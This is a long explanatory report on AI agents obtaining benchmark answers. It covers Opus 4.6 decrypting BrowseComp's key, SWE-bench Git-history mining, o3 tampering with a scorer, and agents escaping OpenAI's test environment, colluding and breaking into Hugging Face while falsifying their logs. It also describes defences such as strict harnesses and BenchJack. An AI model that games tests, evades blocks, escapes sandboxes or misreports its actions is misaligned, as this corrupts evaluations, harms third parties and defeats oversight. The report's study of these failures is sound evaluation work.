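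Keeping published answers out of models' reach is difficult because anyone can make another copy. HLE and GPQA both require users to request access on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found that other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 set out to decrypt BrowseComp's answers and found a second copy on Hugging Face when its web tool could not process the original file.

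Many copies have nothing suspicious in their address. One agent in Pang and colleagues' audit found an answer in "observation-masking-eval-logs", a dataset of records from earlier test runs. A rule that blocks the word "browsecomp" would not catch it. A rule that lists only github.com also misses GitHub's raw files, which GitHub serves from a separate domain. Evaluators also create new leaks when they print sample questions with answers in research papers, or publish transcripts that let one agent read how another solved the task.

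An evaluator can usually block Hugging Face without harming the test, but blocking research papers and forums also cuts the agent off from legitimate evidence. Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters with a check of the retrieved text for the question's exact wording. This check catches copies at unfamiliar addresses, but not paraphrases or translations.

Benchmark makers can't rule out such leaks in advance. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that a model may find answers this way in one run and not in another, so the evaluator has to check every run. They recommend cutting off network access as the main control, but a test of web research needs something to search. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* suggests using a frozen, dated snapshot of the web. The evaluator can search the snapshot for copies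 of the questions beforehand, but the agent is then no longer tested on the live web.

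## The model that identified its test and decrypted the answers

OpenAI encrypted the published answers to its BrowseComp benchmark so that search engines couldn't return them in readable form. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had obtained the answers to two BrowseComp questions by working out which test it was taking, finding the encrypted file and decrypting it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, Anthropic knew of no earlier case in which a model had identified a benchmark without being told its name and then obtained the benchmark's answers instead of working out the question.

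BrowseComp has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history and politics. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that the benchmark's creators confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve them. Selecting questions this way favours ones that few real users would ask.

Anthropic ran the test with a team of agents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes an orchestrator, a copy of the model that has no tools and can only create subagents and give them work. The subagents can search the web, open pages and run code. Running code helps with legitimate research, such as filtering a long list, but it also made the decryption possible.

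### From a failed search to the answer key

In the run that The Decoder describes in most detail, the agents began with ordinary research. They processed about 30 million tokens (word fragments that language models read and write) from dozens of platforms and in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, the model generated a new hypothesis: "maybe this is a question from the GAIA benchmark dataset". GAIA is a test for AI agents.

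The question was so specific that the model suspected somebody had made it up, perhaps for an exam or a benchmark. It also considered that the question might have no answer and be a test of whether an AI would admit that. If it had settled on that explanation, it might have reported that it couldn't find the answer, but it searched for the test instead.

The model checked 122 of GAIA's 165 public questions and ruled GAIA out. It then worked through other benchmarks it knew of and sent subagents to find BrowseComp and a way to decrypt it. BrowseComp's public scoring code includes the decryption step because grading requires the real answers. The model found the method and the password there, then wrote its own decryption program.

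The model could not process the original data file with its web tool, so it used the copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers. BrowseComp encrypts its questions too, so the model could not have found the right entry without decrypting the file.

Finally, the model searched the web and found evidence that the decrypted answer was correct. This does not show that it could have solved the question unaided, because BrowseComp's answers are designed to be easy to verify. This answer was probably very hard to find, since the model had already used 30 million tokens on research without finding it. In the second case, the model submitted the decrypted answer without checking it.

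*Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that one run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median, so a typical question took about 1.1 million. If this was the same run, the agents had used roughly three quarters of their tokens on ordinary research before the model changed its approach. Anthropic limited a single agent to 10 million tokens on this benchmark. If it counted tokens the same way, a single agent could not have searched for as long as the team did.

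### How BrowseComp scrambles its answers

BrowseComp's encryption uses an operation called XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. A computer stores the letter A as the byte 0x41, where "0x" marks a number in base 16. XOR with the key 0x2B turns that byte into 0x6A, the letter j. Applying the same key again restores the A.

| Step | Base 16 | Binary |
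|---|---|---|
| Original letter (A) | 0x41 | 0100 0001 |
| Key | 0x2B | 0010 1011 |
| Encrypted letter (j) | 0x6A | 0110 1010 |
| Same key again | 0x2B | 0010 1011 |
| Decrypted letter (A) | 0x41 | 0100 0001 |

BrowseComp's code encrypts each answer by turning a password into a 32-byte key and repeating that key along the text. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, points out that the password is in the same file as the encrypted questions and answers. Anyone can download that file without logging in, so recovering the answers takes less work than it would if the password were secret. The password is the benchmark's canary string, a marker originally meant to reveal copies of the test in training data.

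Encrypting the test data prevents many accidental leaks, even when the key is published beside it. A scraper, which is a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects only meaningless characters, so a model that trains on them learns no answers. A search engine also can't match the words of a question to the encrypted text. But a person, or an AI agent that can search the web and run code, can still follow the published instructions to decrypt the data.

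### How much of an achievement the decryption was

flyingpenguin calls Anthropic's account "disinformation". On this view, the model only copied a five-line function and applied it to data whose key was in the next column, so "obfuscation" is a better word than "encryption".

The complaint about the wording is fair. Saying that the model cracked an encryption scheme may suggest that it broke a cipher, which it did not, so the run is no evidence of skill in cryptography. The unusual part came before the decryption, when the model inferred from the style of a question that it was probably taking a test, eliminated one candidate test, identified another, and assembled the code, the password and the data from public sources. flyingpenguin also thinks the interesting part was the discovery of a second copy of the data.

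The blog also argues that genuine access controls worked. Login requirements blocked six attempts and the file format stopped three more. But the format problem was a limitation of Anthropic's web tool, and in the run described above the model got around it by finding a copy in another format. A login protects the data better, but only until someone with access uploads an open copy, as users have done with Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA.

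The weakness of the encryption matters less for judging the model's conduct, because a model can know that answers aren't meant for it however easy they are to decrypt. Opus 4.6 had already guessed that it was taking a test when it searched for a way to decrypt the answers, so it probably understood what they were for.

Anthropic does not classify the behaviour as a security problem, because nobody had restricted how the model could search. The Decoder reports that the company is nevertheless concerned about how far a model might go to complete a task, especially a long and expensive one. The lack of a restriction is a reasonable ground for not blaming the model, but the answers are still invalid as measurements. Anthropic itself treats them as illegitimate. In the system card's changelog, it attributes the corrected scores to an improved "cheating detection pipeline". By CAISI's definition,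 which depends on the effect on the score, the two decryptions were clearly cheating.

### How often it happened

Anthropic's improved check flagged 11 team answers, of which nine came from ordinary leaks and two from the decryptions. On 16 other questions, the model tried to get the encrypted answers and failed.

| What happened | Questions | Share of 1,266 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leak | 9 | 0.71% |
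| Successful decryption | 2 | 0.16% |
| Failed attempt to reach the encrypted answers | 16 | 1.26% |

In four cases, the model searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply. The strategy may therefore have lost as many points as it gained, although the model might have failed those four questions anyway.

Accounts of the incident often quote two rates, 0.87% for the team and 0.24% for a single agent. These appear to be the shares of answers that Anthropic flagged, which were 11 of 1,266 for the team and three for the single agent. The Decoder instead presents them as the frequency of the benchmark-hunting behaviour, and *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* describes them as rates of "unconventional problem-solving". Most of the team's 11 were ordinary leaks, however, and attempts to get at the encrypted answers, successful or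 not, occurred on 18 questions, or 1.4%.

The difference between the team and the single agent is also uncertain. If both were equally prone to unintended answers, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The single agent's three cases are only those that the original check missed, so the two counts may not be comparable. Still, a team runs more searches, so it could plausibly come across more answers.

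Anthropic corrected the two scores in different ways. It reran the team's 11 questions, and the team lost only three correct answers, which brought its score to 86.57%. For the single agent, Anthropic marked the three flagged answers wrong without rerunning them, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If it had also marked the team's 11 answers wrong, the team would have scored 85.94%, and its lead would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8.

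### Traces of earlier agents

Anthropic also found that some online shops automatically generate pages from search queries, and that these pages preserve queries made by earlier agents.

A query records what an agent was looking for, which may be wrong, so it is much less useful than a reference answer. But such a page is hard for evaluators to guard against because it exists only as a by-product of somebody's test. A blocklist based on the benchmark's name is unlikely to catch it, since the shop has nothing to do with the benchmark and the query might not mention it. Keeping transcripts private doesn't help either, because the query is on somebody else's website.

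These traces also mean that runs on the open web are not completely independent, because one agent's search can change what a later agent finds.

### Whether 18 runs make a pattern

Anthropic argues that 18 runs, two successful and 16 failed, independently converged on the same strategy, and it takes this as evidence of a reproducible pattern. The argument depends on the runs being independent, but preserved queries probably gave too little information to explain the convergence, and 18 cases on different questions are too many to dismiss as a fluke.

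However, all 18 runs used the same model, benchmark and kind of harness. They are good evidence that Opus 4.6 tends to do this in Anthropic's set-up, but they are little evidence about other models. In Pang and colleagues' audit, one agent also guessed which benchmark its question came from and looked for the data file, which is some evidence that the behaviour occurs elsewhere. Rerunning the 18 questions several times under the original conditions and counting how often the model looked for the answer key again would test reproducibility more directly.

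The overall rate of 1.4% may also understate the tendency. In the best-documented run, the model began to suspect a test only after ordinary research had failed for a very long time. If that is the usual trigger, the rate should be calculated only from questions on which the agents got stuck. If they got stuck on a tenth of the benchmark, for example, or about 127 questions, the 18 attempts would give a rate of 14%.

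### What the score can still support

In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) call the behaviour "evaluation-time answer-key recovery" to distinguish it from an overlap between test and training data. They ask what claims a score can still support when a model behaves differently in a test. They define the Evaluation Differential as ED = P_T − P_D, where P_T is the model's average result under test-like conditions and P_D is its average result on the same tasks under conditions like ordinary use.

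Vishwarupe and colleagues expect ED to be positive on the BrowseComp questions where the model used the answer key, because a user's own research question has no answer key to recover. They can't estimate the size of ED for the whole benchmark because Anthropic did not publish results on comparable everyday requests.

Running the same benchmark more times would not solve this problem, because an average over mixed conditions cannot reveal ED. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models that both score 50% over an equal mix of test-like and ordinary conditions. The first always succeeds in test-like conditions and always fails in ordinary ones, so its ED is 1. The second succeeds half the time in both, so its ED is 0.

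They conclude that the BrowseComp score supports a claim about what Opus 4.6 can do under the observed conditions, but not about how well it would do web research for users. That seems right, although the decryptions add very little to the uncertainty. Even if all 11 flagged answers were counted as wrong, the score would fall by less than one percentage point. The unusual difficulty of the questions makes everyday performance harder to predict than the decryptions do, and any unintended answers that Anthropic's check missed might too.

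Vishwarupe and colleagues also observe that the model got around BrowseComp by using the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Finding an obscure file on the web is itself a web-research task. Better research agents should therefore be better at finding answer keys, but they should also get stuck less often and have less reason to look for them.

### Later results on BrowseComp

Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, appears to need much less searching. *Section 6*, an online summary of the capabilities chapter in its system card, reports that the model scored 86.9% while using about 226,000 tokens per question, compared with 1.11 million for Opus 4.6. If long, fruitless searches prompt a model to look for the test, this efficiency should make the behaviour rarer.

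The summary also reports that Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of the questions correctly without any tools, and describes this as a sign of limited contamination in training. Many of those answers may have come from general knowledge or reasoning. But 24.0% is about 304 questions, and if the model had memorised the answers to only a tenth of them, that would still be nearly three times as many answers as Anthropic flagged in the Opus 4.6 team's runs. Encrypting the file does not prevent memorisation once readable copies of the answers are in the training data.

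By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it had improved its BrowseComp blocklist and rerun the benchmark on older models. It published the blocklist in the system card. Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% with an orchestrator and subagents. The second score can't be compared directly with Opus 4.6's 86.57%, because Anthropic had since removed the orchestrator's limit of 1 million tokens. Neither score shows whether Opus 4.8 looked for the answer key, since the 11 unintended answers in the earlier test changed the multi-agent total by only three questions.

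## Reading solutions stored in a task's own files

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use bugs that developers have already fixed, so each answer is public from the start, in the merged pull request, the project's later history and newer releases. An agent can find the fix by looking at what happened next in the project, so it doesn't need to identify the benchmark the way Claude Opus 4.6 identified BrowseComp. Sometimes that information is in the folder the agent is supposed to repair.

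### The SWE-bench history loophole

Most software projects record their history with a program called Git. Each saved change, or commit, points to the one before it, so Git can trace the history back from any commit. Branches and tags are names for particular commits, and developers usually tag each release. Git keeps all of this in a hidden folder inside the project, so anyone who copies the project also copies its history.

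To set up a task, SWE-bench's software copied the project and reset its files to the base commit, the state of the code just before the fix. The usual command for listing history, `git log`, then showed only earlier commits. Because the designers knew later commits might still be reachable, they deleted the copy's link to the online project and the branches that came with it, but they left the tags. A later release's tag gives access to that release and all the commits leading up to it, including the fix. An agent that ran `git log --all` therefore saw the later commits too and could display any of them in full.

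In September 2025 Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents were doing this. In one example, while working on pytest, a Python testing tool, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote that the bug was "already identified and fixed in later versions of pytest" and decided to apply the same fix. SWE-bench's developers replied that they had thought their code was enough to hide the later history. They released new images (ready-made copies of the sandbox that evaluators download) without that history. Based on a quick preliminary search, they also believed that only recent models had used the loophole, and in a small fraction of runs. They may be right, but they had no automatic way to check older transcripts.

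The repair helped only evaluators who replaced their old images. IQuestLab, which makes the open coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, had not replaced its images when it announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the company reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the Git history. In other accounts, 24.4% is the share of all runs in which the model used `git log`. That is a weaker claim, because the command also lists legitimate earlier commits. The model's score of 81.4% is 407 of 500 tasks. If it had copied the answers to about 100 of those tasks and could have solved none of them itself, its corrected score would have been about 61%. The actual drop was 26 tasks,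 so the model could apparently solve most of the suspect tasks without the fix.

Comparing a submitted patch with the gold patch is an easy way to look for copying. SWE-bench (2025) reported that 1.7% of patches in one submission matched exactly, which its developers considered normal. In another submission, a group of 1,736 patches had an extremely high match rate, probably because the submitter had included the gold patches by mistake. The check catches wholesale copying, but it misses an agent that reads the fix and rewrites it slightly.

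### Cursor's audit and rerun

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding model, Composer 2.5. Cursor examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum reasoning setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Jain doesn't explain how Cursor chose the runs, but SWE-bench Pro's public set has 731 tasks, so Cursor probably examined one run of every task rather than selecting suspicious runs.

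A language model read each task and transcript, without knowing whether the run had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the Git history in the sandbox. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. Jain gives no error rate for these judgements.

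Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness. The harness replaced each project's history with a single commit, restoring the original only for scoring, and blocked internet access except to approved package registries, the sites programmers install software from. Cursor did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Model and setting | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
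|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

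Opus 4.8's SWE-bench Pro score fell by 14 points. It would have fallen by about 55 if the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks on which it retrieved the fix. The model therefore seems to have looked up many fixes that it could have found on its own, and the 63% figure is much better evidence of how it worked than of how far its score was inflated.

The 14 points are only an estimate of the inflation. The strict harness also blocked access to documentation, so the agent may have failed some tasks it would otherwise have solved honestly. But a package registry can offer a newer release that contains the fix, so the agent may still have been able to obtain some solutions. Cursor's images also predated SWE-bench's repair, which would have made history mining easier than it is with current images.

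Even with this uncertainty, more than half of Opus 4.8's apparent improvement over the older Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual disappeared in the rerun. Opus 4.8 led by 14.8 points in the standard harness and by 6.0 in the strict one. Cursor has a commercial reason to cast doubt on public benchmarks, since it promotes its own private one. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain writes that the company doesn't regard the standard score as reliable.

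The sandbox can also reveal that a fix exists without containing it. One Multilingual task came from a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data files. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the system's copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

### Closing one route after another

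Poolside, another company that trains coding models, discovered the problem when a score looked too good. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin report that the SWE-bench Pro score of a Laguna M.1 training run jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That score would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models, yet its results on other benchmarks had not jumped. The task images still contained later Git history, and the agent was searching it for the fix. Poolside found the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench and in the build code of SWE-PolyBench. SWE-bench Multilingual had removed the extra branches but kept the tags.

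After Poolside pruned the history, agents tried to download the project from GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives, package registries and the code host Bitbucket. Not all of these attempts succeeded. Blocking GitHub also caused trouble because the harness needed the site to install software, and agents have good reasons to read the source code of the libraries a project depends on.

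DataCurve, a company that sells training data for coding models, avoided published fixes by having engineers write 113 new tasks, drawn from 91 projects, for its benchmark, DeepSWE. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) also reports how often models tried to recover a fix from Git history, based on the company's own trials and SWE-bench Pro transcripts. Opus 4.6 tried in 25% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 18%. Google's Gemini models averaged about 1%, and DataCurve saw no cases among OpenAI's GPT models.

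Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself* presents the 18% as a share of one Opus version's passes and describes the leak as occurring in DeepSWE. Shi, who works at DataCurve, refers to attempts and says the behaviour was frequent in SWE-bench Pro runs. Shi's account is more plausible because an original DeepSWE task has no merged fix to find. The distinction between attempts and passes also helps explain why Opus 4.6 searched the history so often in DataCurve's sample but lost less than a point in Cursor's strict harness. An attempt doesn't raise the score if the search fails or if the model could have solved the task anyway.

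Evaluators can themselves leak answers while checking for leaks. Mentat reports that somebody published very low solve rates for one model on DeepSWE and withdrew them because the testers had added the acceptance tests to the sandbox before the agent started. Mentat's summary blames the benchmark's own testers, but its text attributes the numbers to "an auditor", so it isn't clear that DataCurve made the mistake. DeepSWE's version 1.1 now keeps only the base commit and runs the scorer separately from the agent.

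### The revision of SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, revised it with the AI company Reflection AI in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model had copied the reference solution verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The other 114 account for 15.6 points on the 731-task benchmark, close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's rerun. The true effect of blocking GitHub is probably somewhat smaller, because a model retested only on tasks it solved will fail some by chance.

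OpenAI had encouraged developers to switch to this benchmark when SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure, and frontier scores on its public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An effect of about 15 points could not explain most of that rise, but it is large enough to change the ranking of the top models.

The revised version removes later history, lets the agent connect only to the model over the network, and scores each patch in a fresh copy of the sandbox. The fresh copy was needed because some agents that could no longer download a software package fabricated one, and the old scorer accepted it.

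Dan and colleagues also repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks, mostly because of faults in the tests, the scorer or the descriptions. In 22 of them, the instructions gave away part of the solution or tests. A task from the email program Tutanota told the agent which block of code to update, and around which function. The rewritten version describes only how the program should behave. Engineers who reviewed the flagged tasks rejected 26 claims of a leaked solution, more than they upheld, which suggests that leaks of this kind are easy to overreport.

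Before locking the network, the researchers let Claude Opus 5 attempt the 642 remaining tasks with internet access. It contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. These rates are far below the 57% that Cursor found for Opus 4.8, but the prompts and harnesses differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer model is more honest. With the network locked, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, so it did not need to look up the fixes during the test. It may have remembered some of them, though, because they were public before its training.

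Hiding the tests still matters in the revised version because many of the tests are weak. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found incorrect patches that pass the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch was just a table of the sixteen queries that the tests use. An agent that could read those tests could pass without understanding the problem.

### How training can teach the habit

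Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, so if copying the fix passes the tests, the model learns to copy fixes. A leak in a training task can therefore do more lasting damage than one in a benchmark.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, found that its GLM-5.2 model downloaded solution code from GitHub during training and searched the file system for hidden evaluation files, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. In some cases, the model chained commands to find the secret tests and feed them into a program that produced the solution. It did this kind of thing more often than its predecessor. Zhipu AI added a filter that flags suspicious commands and a language model that judges their purpose. If the judge decides that a command is cheating, the system blocks it and returns a dummy response,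 and the run continues.

GLM-5.2 also interpreted a prohibition narrowly in one run of *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which plants a solution and the tests in a folder marked for administrators. Its instructions prohibited reading the folder's contents, but it had already run the programs inside. In its reasoning, it noted that the rule mentioned only reading and wrote, "Running them is okay?"

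Other developers have found answers in places not meant to store them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 60 training environments that gave the model some form of the reference answer, most often through feedback text, error messages or extra data attached to a tool's result. In SWE-smith, a collection of tasks with artificial bugs, each bug was an uncommitted edit to otherwise correct code, so one standard Git command displayed the edit and another undid it.

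Agents still copied solutions after developers removed the version history. In one audit of a different task collection, agents fetched the project or the pull request from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions after the developers had cleaned the sandbox. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents copying finished code from folders left over by the build process and from a second copy of the source. The agents in *AuraForge* (2026) found the missing code among installed packages, including their own harness's packages.

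*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more systematic defence. After removing later commits, its developers had a "hack agent" search every environment for remaining leaks. They fixed what it found and ran it again until it could no longer cheat successfully. This is useful, but it doesn't prove that no leaks remain, since the model in training may find some that the hack agent missed.

### Answers inside the scorer, and training on the test

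A scorer sometimes has to compute the correct answer to check the agent's. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes such a task in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The scorer compared the kernel's output with a known correct result and measured how long the kernel took.

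Instead of doing this calculation, the program that o3 submitted traced back through the chain of functions that had called it, found the correct result that the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled a step that the timing depended on, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. Taking the result was answer access, and interfering with the timing was grader gaming. The model is unlikely to have misunderstood the task, since o3 wrote in a code comment that "if we can see the pre-computed reference tensor we simply return it" (a tensor is an array of numbers). The program could take the result because it had access to the scorer's memory. Running the scorer as a separate program would have prevented this.

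A participant in a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, reproduced METR's finding on another task, in which the agent has to speed up a model's training. A language model judged that o3 had cheated in all ten runs. Telling o3 explicitly that it must train the model and couldn't copy a reference model did not stop the cheating. Ten runs of one task are too few to estimate a general rate, but they make it less plausible that o3 simply misunderstood the rules.

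Test answers can also leak through a model that the agent trains. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small language model and a powerful graphics chip, and has to train the model further to improve it. The agent's score depends on how well the trained model does on a benchmark. PostTrainBench reports that agents sometimes trained the model on the test set, or downloaded an already tuned model instead of training one.

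This is ordinary training-data contamination for the small model, like that of Soofi S, but it is self-initiated answer access for the agent. To detect it, an evaluator has to examine what the agent did during training and what data it used, because the access happens before the final test. If the benchmark has a separate training portion, the agent may legitimately use it, so forbidding all use of the benchmark's data would be too broad.

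### Automated searches for exposed answers

The cases above were discovered after models had used the loopholes. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to find such flaws beforehand. They identified eight types of flaw from past incidents, including "answers shipped with the test", and then built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark.

BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs, including where the scorer handles material that the tested agent can change. It then searches for the eight types of flaw. Finally, it writes a working exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point to try to get the highest score without solving any tasks. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a real test.

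Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular agent benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. WebArena, which tests whether agents can use websites, stores the reference answers to its 812 tasks in a plain text file. An agent running on the same machine can open that file, and BenchJack exploited this. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack got a perfect score without reading answers, by using a nine-line file that makes every test report a pass.

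Unlike a model taking a test, BenchJack had instructions to cheat, so these results show what a determined attacker could do but not how often models find the same flaws on their own. The 219 flaws also cover all eight types, so that total isn't a count of exposed answers.

The researchers extended BenchJack to repair benchmarks by alternating between finding an exploit and patching it. On four benchmarks without fundamental design faults, the share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. Within three rounds, it could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use. Leaked files are among the easier flaws to patch because the evaluator can usually move them somewhere the agent can't reach, while solutions published on the open web are harder to remove.

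### When reading the history is part of the job

Programmers often consult a project's history to find out when a bug appeared or why someone wrote a line a certain way. If they have to stay on an old version, copying a fix back from a later release makes sense, and Claude 4 Sonnet's plan for pytest would have been good engineering. But a SWE-bench task puts the agent in the position of a maintainer at the time of the bug report, when no later release existed.

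*The Verification Horizon* (2026) defines "repository-history mining" as using the local history to reconstruct a future fix instead of working it out from the current code. Its examples of evidence include `git log` and searches of old commits, but these commands alone prove little because they also appear in honest debugging. An evaluator has to check whether the command returned anything from after the base commit and whether the agent used it.

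One of Poolside's own examples is doubtful for this reason. An agent fixing a bug in astropy, an astronomy library, tried to download another release to read the function it was repairing. Adams and colleagues present this as a search for a reference solution, but the agent said it wanted a much older version, from before recent changes, which is unlikely to contain a later fix. They are more cautious about another run, in which an agent writing a graphics program found a similar, well-known program on its author's website. Relating a problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill, and the program the agent found was not a direct copy of the answer.

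How much history an evaluator should remove depends on how the task was made. If the task is a bug from a project's past, the fix is in later commits, so an evaluator can delete those and keep the earlier ones for the agent to study how the code developed. *AuraForge* instead removes an existing feature and has the agent reimplement it, so the earlier history contains the answer too. Its developers first tried hiding only the commits with the reference code, but features are usually built over many commits, and agents continued to exploit the ones that remained.

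## Breaking out of the test environment in search of answers

Until July 2026, the known cases involved answers in the agent's own sandbox or on web pages that anyone could open. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing on a security benchmark escaped a test environment without internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the dataset host. OpenAI first described this as a search for the test's solutions. An outside investigation later concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

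The benchmark was ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, the agent receives a program with a real, known vulnerability and must develop an attack that retrieves a flag. The instructions limited the agent to that vulnerability and stated that it would fail if it got the flag another way.

### What happened in July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describe the following sequence of events.

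| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its security tests after repairing damage from earlier agent activity |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and begin exchanging messages |
| 8–9 July | Agents work out how to produce the flags |
| 10 July | An agent finds login details of Hugging Face users exposed online |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems, until the company locks them out |
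| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face by combining exposed login details with previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Some also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. METR found such falsification, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

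According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also took private files, including one of 731 MB, belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym.

### Three accounts of what the agents wanted

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". It called these findings preliminary, but the explanation spread quickly. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described a break-in "to steal the answers to a benchmark". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) used the broader phrase "information needed to complete an evaluation", which has proved more accurate.

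Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They found that the agents had already gained access to the answers on their own initiative before the attack on Hugging Face began. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which serve as the answer key, and could produce the expected flag for any task.

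The agents kept going because they didn't think the flag would be enough. Some had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended vulnerability. They expected a model to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained another way. They might learn from details of the scorer how to make an illegitimate flag look legitimate, which is grader gaming rather than a search for answers.

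METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. It found that 97 had shown interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

OpenAI's August post, published on the same day as METR's findings, calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. But it also says that most agents already had the correct flag and many continued attacking Hugging Face because of the check they expected.

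| Account | What the agents wanted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | Test solutions | The first days of an internal investigation |
| METR, 26 August | Mainly information about the scorer | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and the contents of the message board |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Solutions, and a way past the expected check | Internal records of the incident and of earlier training |

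METR's account has the most direct evidence about motives because it draws on what individual agents wrote when they joined, but its percentages are rough. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely, and they considered the two main motives hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, classified the transcripts, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The 100 agents joined when the message board was already full of plans to trick the scorer, so the sample may overstate how common that motive was in the incident as a whole.

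OpenAI could examine far more material, including the training of the models involved. But its phrase "looking up solutions" could describe several things an agent might have done on Hugging Face, and the company was investigating its own failure.

On 8 July, agents were asking one another for public material about the tests. The next day, one broke into a copy of CyberGym that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, to check whether an earlier agent there had solved its task. It found nothing useful. METR traces the search for Hugging Face logins to an agent that was trying to get a restricted dataset of another model's CyberGym runs.

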